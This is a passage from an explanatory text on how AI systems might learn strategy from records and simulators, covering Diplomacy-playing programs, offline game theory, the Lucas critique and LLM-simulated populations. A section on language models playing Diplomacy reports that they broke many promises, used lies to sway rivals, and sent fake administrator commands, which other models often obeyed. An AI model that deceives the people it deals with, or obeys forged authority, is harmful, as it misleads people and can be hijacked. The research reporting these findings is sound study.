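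Another dialogue system, which went into commercial use, avoided estimating long-term values. In *Grounded in Reality*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on conversations between pharmacists and patients for an online service run by the Chinese company Alibaba. At each point in a conversation, another language model identified what the pharmacist later found out. The trained model earned a reward for asking about the same things, and for stopping when the pharmacist had learned enough. This makes learning more stable, but it ties the model to the pharmacists' goals. Wei and colleagues note that the model inherited the pharmacists' preference for short conversations.

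In a four-week live test on a service with thousands of daily users, the model gathered complete information in 93% of conversations, and 88% of its questions were good by the company's measure. Its conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as those in a parallel service staffed by people. The test randomly assigned users to the new model or the previous one, but the purchase figure came from a comparison with historical data from the human service. Some of the difference may therefore reflect who used each service and when, the same kind of confounding that made Facebook's advertisements look so effective.

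## Diplomacy: human records, self-play and opponents who respond

The people who played Overcooked with an AI had no reason to resist its help. In the board game Diplomacy, every other player is a rival trying to guess what the others will do. Researchers have still built programs that play it about as well as human experts. The programs learned from recorded games and from practice against copies of themselves, and played live opponents only in tests.

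### The game

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the early twentieth century. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Each player begins with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each centre.

Every turn, the players talk in private, write down their orders and reveal them all at once. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water or support another unit. All units are equally strong, so a unit needs another's support to drive out an opponent. The supporting unit may belong to a different player. Nobody gets far without such help, but players don't have to give the help they promised, and only one can win.

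Experienced players often stop each other from reaching 18 centres, and the game then ends in a draw. Researchers usually score a draw by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing by the sum of the squares. If three players are left with 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. Most of the research has used a version called no-press, in which players can communicate only through their moves.

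### Imitation and search

In 2019, Philip Paquette and colleagues trained a neural network called DipNet to predict the moves people had made in a large collection of recorded games. It plays by making the moves it predicts a person would make.

A year later, Jonathan Gray and colleagues added search. Before each turn, their program SearchBot uses a network trained on human games to list plausible orders for all seven players. It works out the board that would follow from each combination and estimates how well each player would then do. It then looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, and plays its part. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that one SearchBot playing with six DipNets scored 49%, while one DipNet playing with six SearchBots scored 0.8%. Both programs had learned from human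 games, but SearchBot could also use the rules to work out the results of moves before making them.

### Self-play without human data

Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory also trained a program called DORA without human records. It started from random networks and improved through self-play, playing against copies of itself. At each turn of a practice game, one network proposes orders for every player and another estimates the value of the resulting boards. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposed orders and plays it. Training then moves both networks towards the result.

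Good moves can be very hard to find this way. In one position, only two of Austria's possible sets of orders could dislodge a French unit, and choosing at random would find one of them about once in a million attempts. DORA therefore also takes moves that already look good and tries changing the orders of a few neighbouring units.

The researchers first tested DORA in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. They invited some of the version's best human players, who could practise against DORA as often as they liked before the scored games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% in 13 games as France, the harder side. Its overall average, corrected for luck, was 78%.

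DORA did not need information about how people play, because the two-player game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, an equilibrium strategy does at least as well on average against any opponent as it would against a perfect one. But DORA only approximates an equilibrium. When the researchers trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of DORA, that program won between 86% and 91% of its games. A strategy that beats top human players can therefore still have serious weaknesses that an opponent can find with enough practice against it.

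There is no such guarantee with seven players. The researchers trained a new DORA for the full game, again from scratch, and compared it with SearchBot and a third program. The third program began with networks trained on human games and improved through self-play, but kept using the human-trained network to propose moves in practice games. The table gives the average score of one copy of a program playing against six copies of another.

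| One copy of | With six SearchBots | With six DORAs | With six of the third program |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Third program (human start, then self-play) | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

A lone SearchBot scored almost nothing against six DORAs, yet a lone DORA scored less than an equal share against six SearchBots. This is probably because the seven-player game has many equilibria, which work like conventions. Suppose England and Germany would both gain from attacking France. England could attack with German support, or Germany could attack with English support. Either arrangement is stable once both players expect it, but if they expect different ones, both may attack or both may offer support, and the plan fails.

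A program that practises only with copies of itself learns one set of conventions and gets no evidence that people use another. Even two versions of DORA trained from different random starting points could not cooperate. A single copy of one scored only 3.2% in games with six copies of the other, and only 7.5% when the roles were reversed.

### Staying close to human play

Recorded games show which conventions people use, but a program that only imitates people usually plays worse than they do. Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues introduced a method in 2022, called piKL, that improves on human play without moving too far from it. Each player in the program's search chooses a policy π to maximise

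expected score − λ × D(π, τ)

Here τ is a fixed policy learned by imitating people, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all moves a of π(a) × log(π(a) / τ(a)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. The number λ (lambda) sets the penalty for departing from human habits. If Q(a) is the expected score after move a, the best policy is

π(a) proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

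Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B's expected score is 10 percentage points higher. With a λ of 1, the program plays B 11% of the time. With a λ of 0.1, it plays B 23% of the time, and with a λ of 0.01, it almost always plays B. The program never plays a move that the imitation policy gives zero probability, however good the move is.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combined this idea with DORA's self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. When Diplodocus computes what the players will do, it gives each of them a random value of λ. The higher a player's λ, the more closely that player sticks to human habits rather than maximising its score. Diplodocus itself plays with a low λ but models the other players as closer to human habits.

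The researchers tested four programs in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. None of the programs had learned from live games with people.

| Program | How it learned | Average score with six people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play held close to human play | 27% |
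| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a looser hold | 26% |
| BRBot | Practice against imitators of people | 23% |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% |

The standard errors are three or four percentage points. The two versions of Diplodocus came first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games, on a rating that adjusts for starting positions and the strength of opponents. DORA came 32nd. A person came second, averaging 25% over 13 games, so Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim to have shown that Diplodocus is better than the best people. Three expert players also judged the programs without knowing which was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

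DORA's 13% is close to an equal share, so it had learned a fair amount from self-play that was useful against people. But in the two-player game, the same method had been enough to beat top players. More practice would probably not have helped, because DORA's predictions of human moves got worse as training went on, while Diplodocus-High's stayed accurate.

BRBot's result is the most relevant to an AI that has only records. It learned by practising against six copies of a program that imitated people, and its score against real people was within the margin of error of the best score. So a model of people built from records, combined with a simulator of the board, was enough to produce a strong player. Diplodocus seems to have improved on this by assuming that people make fewer bad mistakes than the imitator does. In games against a varied group of programs, where the scores are more precise,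 Diplodocus averaged 28% or 29% and BRBot averaged 18%.

These people could adapt during a game, but anonymity made it hard for them to study a particular program across games. The tournament is therefore weaker evidence about opponents who know whom they are facing and have time to prepare.

### Cicero and conversation

Self-play cannot teach a program to talk to people, because copies that developed a language together would almost certainly not arrive at English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero as the first AI to reach human-level performance in the full game. Cicero learned to talk from human records, including messages between players, from webDiplomacy.net, a website where people play the game. According to the paper's supplement, these messages may contain personal information.

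Cicero infers from the conversation what each player believes and intends. It plans its moves with a variant of piKL and writes messages that serve the plan. It played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

That result does not show how much the conversation contributed. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes a way to separate talk from tactics by comparing the orders players first intended to give, the moves they discussed and the orders they finally gave. A player who changes an order after a suggestion may have been persuaded, and one whose messages contradict their intentions may be lying. The paper attributes Cicero's success mainly to better tactics rather than better communication.

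This may partly reflect what Cicero could learn without live play. A program can calculate exactly how an order will change the board, but it can't calculate a message's effect on its reader in the same way. Recorded conversations are a poor guide to that effect because players tend to propose alliances to people who already seem likely to accept, just as Northfield's canvassers preferred to visit keen voters.

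### Language models as players

General-purpose language models have since made it easier to build a Diplomacy player. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adapted one to the no-press game by having it choose orders for one unit at a time. A player can have more than 10^20 possible sets of orders in a turn, but each unit has only about 26 options. When neither used search, DipLLM averaged 23.0% in a pool of programs, compared with 20.8% for Cicero's move-choosing model.

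DipLLM needed about 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, according to an estimate based on computing power. The data came from games played by DipNet, and piKL calculated values for the moves. DipNet had learned by imitating people, so human records still influenced DipLLM. Xu and colleagues tested DipLLM only against other programs.

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had ordinary language models play the full game, including negotiation, without special training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model. The score added up years survived and centres held, with a bonus for an early win. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 41.2, and the weakest model scored 29.4. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. Newer models are much stronger, so these results probably understate what language models can do now.

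Devstral-Small won three of ten games as France with the basic prompt, and nine of ten with a prompt that urged it to attack and warned that units standing still would never win. The new prompt also gave more examples of support orders, but the model had no further training. A weak result with one prompt can therefore underestimate the strategic knowledge a model already has.

Four models, each tested in eight games, also broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi-K2) of their promises, as judged by another language model. They most often broke promises to support another player's units or join an attack.

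In a separate test, Duffy and colleagues had various models, playing Turkey, try to win over six hostile powers controlled by another small model, Mistral-Small. Lies improved relations in 11% of attempts. A fake administrator's command that the recipient had to obey worked in 31%, while appeals to reason, empathy or fairness rarely worked. People would be much less likely to obey such a command, so these figures are weak evidence of what would persuade them. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that many studies of language models in the game have focused more on who wins than on the negotiations.

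### Why records of good play are not enough

Search can fill gaps in the records when the rules of a game are known. In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) studied what an agent can learn only from records of a contest between two players. Records of the best play can be enough for a pessimistic learner with no opponent, but in a two-player contest records of equilibrium play are not enough, because the agent also has to know what each player would get by doing something else.

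Suppose France and Germany are fighting over a province. France can wait or attack. Germany can rely on an ally or fight alone. The table shows France's chance of ending up with the province, using Cui and Du's numbers. France wants to raise this chance and Germany wants to lower it.

| | Germany relies on its ally | Germany fights alone |
|---|---|---|
| France waits | 25% | 50% |
| France attacks | never recorded | 75% |

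If the ally is loyal, France's attack will fail when Germany relies on that ally, so the missing number is 0%. In the equilibrium, France waits and Germany relies on its ally, because France would reduce its chance from 25% to zero by attacking, and Germany would raise France's chance to 50% by fighting alone.

If the ally is disloyal, the same attack will succeed, so the missing number is 100%. France should then attack no matter what Germany does. Germany's best reply is to fight alone, which limits France's chance of success to 75%.

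The records fit both games, and they include the equilibrium of each. More records of the same three combinations would not help. Cui and Du prove that any pair of strategies a learner recommends will, in one of the two games, leave the players at least 25 percentage points in total short of what they could have guaranteed themselves. A pessimistic France would assume that the missing number is zero and wait. Waiting guarantees a 25% chance, but if the ally is disloyal, France could have guaranteed 75%. A single attack while Germany was relying on its ally would show which game is being played.

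To find an equilibrium from records alone, a learner needs records of every option open to each player while the other keeps to the equilibrium. Cui and Du show that this condition is sufficient, and that no weaker condition on the records works for all such games.

Cui and Du (2022) later proved in *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* that the condition is also sufficient for games with more players whose interests are not completely opposed. The amount of data needed then grows with the sum of the players' options instead of their product. With seven players and ten options each, the sum is 70 and the product is 10 million.

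*Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Bai and Jiang, 2023) shows that in some games a learner doesn't need records of a player's best deviation if it has records of another that is nearly as profitable. This would not help in the example, where each player has only one alternative.

Political records may often lack the deviations that matter most. If a country's alliance deters every attack, the archives will never show whether the ally would have come to its defence. An outsider would need that information to judge whether an attack would work.

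### The objection that the condition is circular

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, object that this coverage condition is circular, a problem they call the "Curse of the Unknown Optimum". Checking whether the records cover deviations from an equilibrium requires knowing the equilibrium, which is what one hoped to learn from the records.

The objection is that we may be unable to confirm that the records are adequate. If they are, a learner may still find the right strategy from them. In the example, an analyst can see that the one missing number matters in both possible games. In a larger contest with thousands of gaps, the analyst would not know which ones matter, which is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to act without a live trial.

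Chen and Zhang propose measuring coverage from a reference policy instead. The records must show what happens when one player does something different while all the others follow that policy. Because the reference policy is known, an analyst can check whether the records do this. The learner then looks for an equilibrium under a penalty for departing from the reference policy, much as piKL penalises departures from human play. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026), by the same researchers, extends the approach to general-sum games.

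An equilibrium with the penalty may not be an equilibrium of the original game. Weakening the penalty brings the two games closer, but the guarantee then requires far more data. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. With a λ of 1, no option can become more than 2.7 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. For seven players, the number of records required includes a factor of e^7, or about 1,100. With a λ of 0.5, an option can become up to 7.4 times as likely, and the factor rises to e^14, or about 1.2 million. These are upper limits, so a learner may need fewer records, but they suggest that strategies far from ordinary behaviour take a lot of data to learn.

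The proofs cover games with a single round of moves. Chen and Zhang leave longer games, hidden information and badly chosen reference policies to future work, and a political strategist would face all three.

### What politics lacks

The Diplomacy programs avoided much of this difficulty because they could calculate the result of any set of orders. They could simulate an attack repeatedly even if nobody had ever tried it. They still had to predict how the other players would respond, and DORA did this badly because it modelled them on itself. In politics, a planner has to estimate both how others will respond and what any action will do. The rules of an election may be public, but nobody can calculate how a speech will affect turnout or whether an army will obey an order.

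Diplomacy players have also left records of thousands of complete games that start from the same position and follow the same rules. Bakhtin and colleagues could set aside about 630 games to check how well Diplodocus predicted human moves. International crises are far fewer, and no two start from the same position. Diplomacy players can also see every unit and know that the others want supply centres, whereas governments rarely know so much about each other.

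DORA lacked knowledge of human conventions, but those used in politics are well documented. Treaties, speeches and memoirs show how governments usually make threats, offer concessions and interpret each other's promises. A language model trained on these texts could start with much better expectations about people than DORA had. To test plans based on those expectations without live trials, it would also need a simulator that could predict the consequences of actions nobody had taken.

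## Economic policy: from the Phillips curve to simulated populations

An economic simulator has to predict how people will behave under policies they have never experienced. Economists learned how difficult this is from the Phillips curve, a recorded link between inflation and unemployment that weakened once governments tried to exploit it.

### The Phillips curve

In 1958, A. W. Phillips compared British wages and unemployment from 1861 to 1957 and found that wages had risen faster in years when unemployment was low. Economists soon found a similar link between prices and unemployment in the United States, and many concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting a little more inflation. This seemed to work in the 1960s. By 1969, American unemployment had fallen to 3.5% and inflation had reached about 5.5%. But in 1975, unemployment was 8.5% and inflation about 9%. A jump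 in oil prices was part of the cause, but Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted in the late 1960s that the link would break down if inflation persisted, because people would come to expect it.

A simple equation captures their argument:

u = u* − a(π − πᵉ)

Here u is unemployment, u* is its normal rate, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The number a measures how strongly unemployment reacts to unexpected inflation. Suppose u* is 6%, a is 0.5 and everyone expects inflation of 2%, so workers and employers set wages accordingly. If inflation turns out to be 6%, wages are low relative to prices, firms hire more people, and unemployment falls to 6 − 0.5 × (6 − 2), or 4%. At the next pay round, workers ask for 6% more. Unemployment returns to 6%, and inflation is still 6%.

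If people always expect last year's inflation rate, keeping unemployment at 4% takes 10% inflation the following year and 14% the year after. Going back to 2% inflation while people expect 6% raises unemployment to 8%.

An analyst whose records come only from years when people expected 2% inflation would find a perfect line, u = 7 − 0.5π, which implies that 6% inflation will keep unemployment at 4% for ever. Randomizing inflation would not have exposed this mistake, so confounding is not the cause. If the central bank had picked a rate between 0% and 4% at random each year, people would have gone on expecting the average of 2%, and the experiment would have confirmed the line. It would have correctly measured the effect of a one-year surprise but given the wrong answer about a permanent policy. A live trial therefore protects against this mistake only if it keeps the policy in place long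 enough for people to get used to it.

### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas turned this into a general objection in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Governments at the time used large models whose equations described, for example, how household spending had varied with income. Lucas argued that such equations summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect the government to do. A new policy can therefore change the equations the government used to choose it.

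Tax credits for buying machinery are another example. A firm will buy its machines now if it expects the credit to end next year, but has no reason to hurry if it expects the credit to last. Estimates based on temporary credits would therefore exaggerate the immediate effect of a permanent one.

Lucas wanted economists to model how people decide. The economist starts with things that policy supposedly doesn't change, such as how patient people are, how much they value leisure and what firms can produce. The economist then works out what people with those aims would expect and do under each policy. This is a way to meet the stability assumption, since the economist is looking for rules of behaviour that stay the same when the government changes its own rules.

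Later critics doubted that economists had found such rules. Many of the new models assumed that people understand the economy and calculate their best response to it, and they often represented the whole population as a single household. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez found that how often firms change their prices, which was supposed to be fixed, had changed along with American inflation. Lucas was right about the danger, but a model with a wrong theory of how people decide can do worse than a model with no such theory. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found that some models built to meet Lucas's demand were less stable across changes in monetary policy than older models fitted to past behaviour.

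### Performative prediction

Machine learning has its own version of the problem. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Using a model with settings θ produces data from a distribution D(θ) that depends on θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same for every θ.

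Suppose an app forecasts the delay on a bridge, and some drivers respond by avoiding the bridge, so that the real delay is 30 minutes minus half the forecast. A forecast of 30 minutes produces a delay of 15. If the app retrains on that result and forecasts 15, the delay is 22.5 minutes, and further rounds bring it closer to 20. A forecast of 20 minutes is performatively stable, meaning it is the best forecast for the data it produces. But if drivers react three times as strongly, so that the delay is 50 minutes minus 1.5 times the forecast, retraining moves the forecast further from 20. Starting from a forecast of 22 minutes, the successive delays are 17, 24.5 and 13.25 minutes.

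Perdomo and colleagues work out when repeated retraining stabilizes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn as data arrive will reach a stable point. The problem resembles Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against equating the two. The drivers in the example, for instance, are not trying to game the forecast.

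A stable point can still be a bad one. Suppose the government in the Phillips curve example wants to minimise unemployment plus 0.05 times the square of inflation. If it takes expectations as given, it will choose 5% inflation, because up to that level each extra point lowers unemployment by more than it raises the inflation term. Once people expect 5%, unemployment is back at 6% and the total is 7.25. The government cannot do better while people expect 5%, so the policy is stable. If everyone expected zero inflation and got it, the total would be only 6. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in 1977. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), methods that search for a stable point end up at the worst available choice.

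To avoid such traps, a learner has to know how D(θ) changes with θ, but records made under one policy come from only one D(θ). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, therefore distinguish learning about a population from steering it. Each round of retraining is also an intervention on real people, so retraining can't help an agent avoid live trials.

### Designing rules with simulated players

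A newer approach is to simulate people who respond to policy and have a computer search for the policy that works best on them. In the AI Economist project, simulated workers gathered materials, traded and built houses while another program set their taxes. Both sides learned by trial and error. The workers learned to move income between tax years, so they responded to policy, as Lucas wanted. But the project's designers assumed the workers' aims. The tax program also chose rates above 50% for everybody and up to 80% for people on lower incomes. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), who review the project in *Deep mechanism design*, doubt that such a plan would be politically acceptable.

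Google DeepMind's researchers tried to base the simulated people on real ones. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) uses a game in which four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One player gets 10 coins, and the other three each get the same amount, which is 10 or fewer. Players choose how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60%, and a rule then divides the fund among them.

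Suppose the players have 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and each contributes half. The fund grows from 8 coins to 12.8. An equal split gives everyone 3.2 coins. Paying people in proportion to their contributions gives the rich player 8 coins and the others 1.6 each. A third rule, which Koster and colleagues call liberal egalitarian, pays people according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed. Everyone contributed half, so everyone gets 3.2 coins. The rich player put in 5 coins and gets only 3.2 back, and may stop contributing.

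The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate people by predicting a player's next contribution, using about 4,000 sets of data from pilot games played under various rules. The simulated players also voted between rules, and were more likely to choose the one that had paid them more relative to their coins. Another program then learned to divide the fund to win votes, using about 10 million simulated games, far more than the researchers could have run with people. They tested the rule it learned on new human players, who tried two rules and voted for one.

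| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal split | 66.2% |
| In proportion to contributions | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on selfish simulated players | 57.2% |
| People trained to divide the fund | 62.4% |

The AI's rule was similar to the liberal egalitarian one, except that it paid almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins. It had no clear advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule when wealth was most unequal, winning 47.4% of the votes.

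The fourth row of the table matters most for the Lucas critique. Its rule came from the same process, but the simulated players had learned to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. When players started with unequal amounts, this rule gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. In games with real people, the rich players soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less. When everyone started with 10 coins, the two AI rules did about equally well. A theory of selfish, rational players was therefore good enough for equal starting amounts but misleading for unequal ones, and it took a test on people to find this out.

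The imitators are open to Lucas's objection too, because they copied people playing under other rules. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox, since designers need a good model of people to find a good rule, but they need the rule to collect the data for the model. Koster and colleagues dealt with it by working in cycles, adding data from new players to improve the imitators. A later method, HCMD-zero, begins with a random rule and doesn't require researchers to choose rival rules. It found a rule that was more popular than strong human-designed ones after about seven cycles, each of which was a live trial with new human play.

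A follow-up, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), needed less repetition. In its game, a rule sets how much money each player receives from a shared pool, and players decide how much to return. What they return grows by 40%, and the game ends early if the pool runs out. The researchers trained imitators on several hundred human games with randomly varied rules, then used simulated games with these imitators to train a program to maximise the players' total earnings. When 40 new groups of people played under the program's rule, they earned about 150% more than under the best of three simple rules. The simulated games closely matched the real ones on earnings, inequality, the number of active players and how long the pool lasted.

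Varying the rule at random probably helped, because it gave the imitators data on how people react to different rules, as a randomised log would. The simulation predicted that games under the new rule would last 271 rounds on average if nobody stopped them. The real games stopped after 40 rounds, so nobody knows whether people would have kept cooperating for that long.

### Language models as simulated people

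Imitators trained on one game cannot play another, but a political strategist would need simulated people who can respond to almost anything. Language models can at least respond to any situation described in words. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) tested whether those responses resemble human behaviour in games that nobody had played before.

They began with a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Both get what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. In an earlier experiment, most people asked for 17 or 18. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no special instructions, asked for 19 in 87% of runs.

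Manning and Horton wrote ten instructions that told the model how many steps ahead to think, and found the mixture that best fitted the human choices. For comparison, they made another mixture from instructions such as "always pick 17". This mixture fitted the original data perfectly but failed when the rules of the game changed, much as the Phillips curve did. The instructions about reasoning still worked, reducing the model's prediction error by 53% to 73% in four new games with 955 people.

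For a larger test, the researchers defined 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the way to win it. They drew 1,500 at random and, after exclusions, had data from 4,249 people. The simulated players had been finished months earlier. On average, they assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that the uninstructed model did, and 1.38 times the probability that standard game theory did. The ratio was only 1.22 against a forecast that every option is equally likely, so predicting strangers' choices in an unfamiliar game remained difficult.

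Manning and Horton suggest that such agents are less vulnerable to the Lucas critique, if vulnerable at all, because a language model can read a new policy and reason about how to respond. Their results give this some support, since the agents adjusted to rules that were absent from their data. But each person played only once, whereas the Phillips curve broke down after people had lived with inflation for some time. A test of first reactions cannot show whether simulated people would learn in the same way. Both researchers also have a financial interest in the company whose software ran the simulations.

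*PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social network of up to 1,000 language-model users, so that a platform can test changes to its recommendations before real people see them. After training on posts and actions from Twitter, the model chose the same action as the real user, such as posting or sharing, 66% of the time, compared with 61% without the training and 36% for random choice.

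The evidence that PolicySim can predict the effects of a policy is much weaker. After simulated users read news about the US Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling, their average opinion moved as the researchers expected, but the researchers did not compare it with polls. They then had an algorithm search for better recommendations, and the share of simulated interactions between people with opposing views rose from 4% to 56%. In another simulated test, limiting the reach of some posts cut the share of misinformed users from 40% to 24%. No real platform has tried either policy.

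A Stanford simulator shows how far off such results can be. *Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over* (Kwok, 2025) describes how Sadegh Shirani and Mohsen Bayati gave 20,000 simulated users the voting reminders from a 2010 Facebook experiment. As in the real experiment, a reminder showing friends who had voted worked better than a plain one, but it raised turnout by 3.9% in the simulation and by about 0.4% in reality. Shirani suspects that real people are more distracted. The simulation also greatly underestimated how much the message affected friends of those who saw it. A campaign that relied on the simulator would choose the right message, but it would expect about ten times as many extra votes as it got and might spend too little on reaching people with influential friends.

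### Copies of individuals

More personal data might make simulated people more realistic. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* by giving each language model one person's answers to more than 500 questions. Each model then played that person, unlike the "digital twins" in the job training study. In 19 new studies on subjects from politics to luxury goods, the researchers asked 1,784 people and the models playing them the same questions and compared 164 outcomes.

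The average correlation between people's answers and their copies' answers was 0.20, where 1 would mean that the copies reproduced the differences between people exactly and 0 that they didn't predict those differences at all. Models given only 14 facts about each person, such as age, sex and party, reached about 0.15. On a measure of how close the answers came to the person's own, the copies and the models given 14 facts both scored 75%, while random answers scored 63%.

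For many policies, the average response matters more than any one person's. The copies' average responses differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations on average, which Peng and colleagues estimate is roughly the error from surveying ten people. A campaign could easily survey more people than that. A survey couldn't so easily replace copies that predicted how each individual would react to a private message, but the low correlation suggests that these copies can't do that well.

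Peng and colleagues list five distortions, which *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) explains in more detail:

- **Insufficient individuation:** the copies' answers vary too little from one person to another.
- **Stereotyping:** the answers are closer to what the person's demographic traits suggest than to what the person says.
- **Representation bias:** the copies are more accurate for some groups than for others.
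- **Ideological biases:** the copies lean in particular directions, such as towards a more favourable view of technology.
- **Hyper-rationality:** the copies are better informed and more rational than the people they represent.

Adding long interviews to the survey answers reduced most of these distortions but did not remove them. Hyper-rationality decreased in only one game, the prisoner's dilemma. These errors could matter a great deal for policy. If a tax fails when 5% of people refuse to pay it, a simulated population with too few unusual people may not reveal the problem.

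### How an optimiser exploits a simulator

A computer that searches a simulator for the best policy tends to pick one whose benefits the simulator overestimates, even if the simulator is accurate on average. Similarly, an offline learner in Overcooked tends to pick actions whose value it overestimates.

Suppose the true values of 1,000 policies follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 1. The simulator scores each policy by adding an error that is independent of the true value, and these errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The highest-scoring policy will typically score about 17.2 points. Errors account for four fifths of the variance in the scores (2² out of 1² + 2²), so only a fifth of that policy's lead over the average is real, and its true value is about 11.4. Searching a million policies instead raises the highest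 score to about 20.9, but the true value of the policy chosen rises only to 12.2.

The errors are often largest for the policies that a search ranks highest. Suppose people have lived only with tax rates between 20% and 40%, and that in this range their total income is 100 minus half the tax rate. A simulator that extends this line will predict that revenue rises all the way to a tax rate of 100%, where people still earn 50 and the government takes all of it. Real people would have no reason to earn anything at that rate. The simulator may be perfect for every policy in the records, but the search can choose policies outside them, where no data has corrected the simulator.

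Designers can limit the search to policies close to those in the data, an approach similar to conservative Q-learning. They can also build several simulators on different assumptions and keep only policies that do well in all of them. Either precaution may exclude the best policy, and simulators based on the same language model may share errors.

The more reliable check is to try the winner on new people, as Koster and colleagues did, which takes far fewer people than the search would have. After 10 million simulated games, they compared their rule with the three standard ones using 2,508 players, who each took part for less than half an hour. An AI could do most of its searching in a simulator and save its live trials for a few promising plans. But the players in such tests had little reason to defeat the rule. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that strategic participants might disrupt a rule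 learned in this way, or behave misleadingly during the trials if they know the designer is learning from them.

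## Language models that predict the results of experiments

A simulated population is useful to a planner only if it responds to a policy roughly as people would. The most direct check is to compare its predicted effects with those found in real experiments. Social scientists have run thousands of experiments, so researchers can make this comparison for hundreds of treatments at once.

### Simulated answers to survey experiments

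In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. In a typical survey experiment, some participants read a message, others read nothing or something else, and everyone then answers the same questions.

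The researchers described an imaginary American to GPT-4, gave it the text that one group of participants had read and the question that followed, and asked how this person would answer. They repeated this for many imaginary people and for each version of the text. The predicted effect is the difference between the average answers. If simulated people rate their support for a carbon tax at an average of 3.4 out of 5 after reading a message and 3.1 without it, the predicted effect is 0.3 points.

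The predictions were strongly correlated with the real effects and about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of a group of people. The correlation was also high for studies that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just remembering results. For the 156 comparisons about which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis, the correlation was 0.81, according to a reanalysis by Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*

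Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be the wrong size. If the real effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 3 points, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with them, but are as far from the truth as predicting zero each time. GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, as the economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the study. In the reanalysis, GPT-4's raw predictions had a mean squared error only 10% lower than predictions of no effect. When Shao and colleagues rescaled the predictions for each study by a factor estimated from the other studies, the reduction rose to 66%. An AI could make the same correction without running its own experiments if it had the results of other people's.

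But shrinking the predicted effects, as one should with GPT-4, may not help with another model. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate an experiment in which Americans were told that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The message changed real participants' beliefs about other people's views more than five times as much as it changed simulated participants' beliefs, so shrinking Sonnet's prediction would have made it less accurate.

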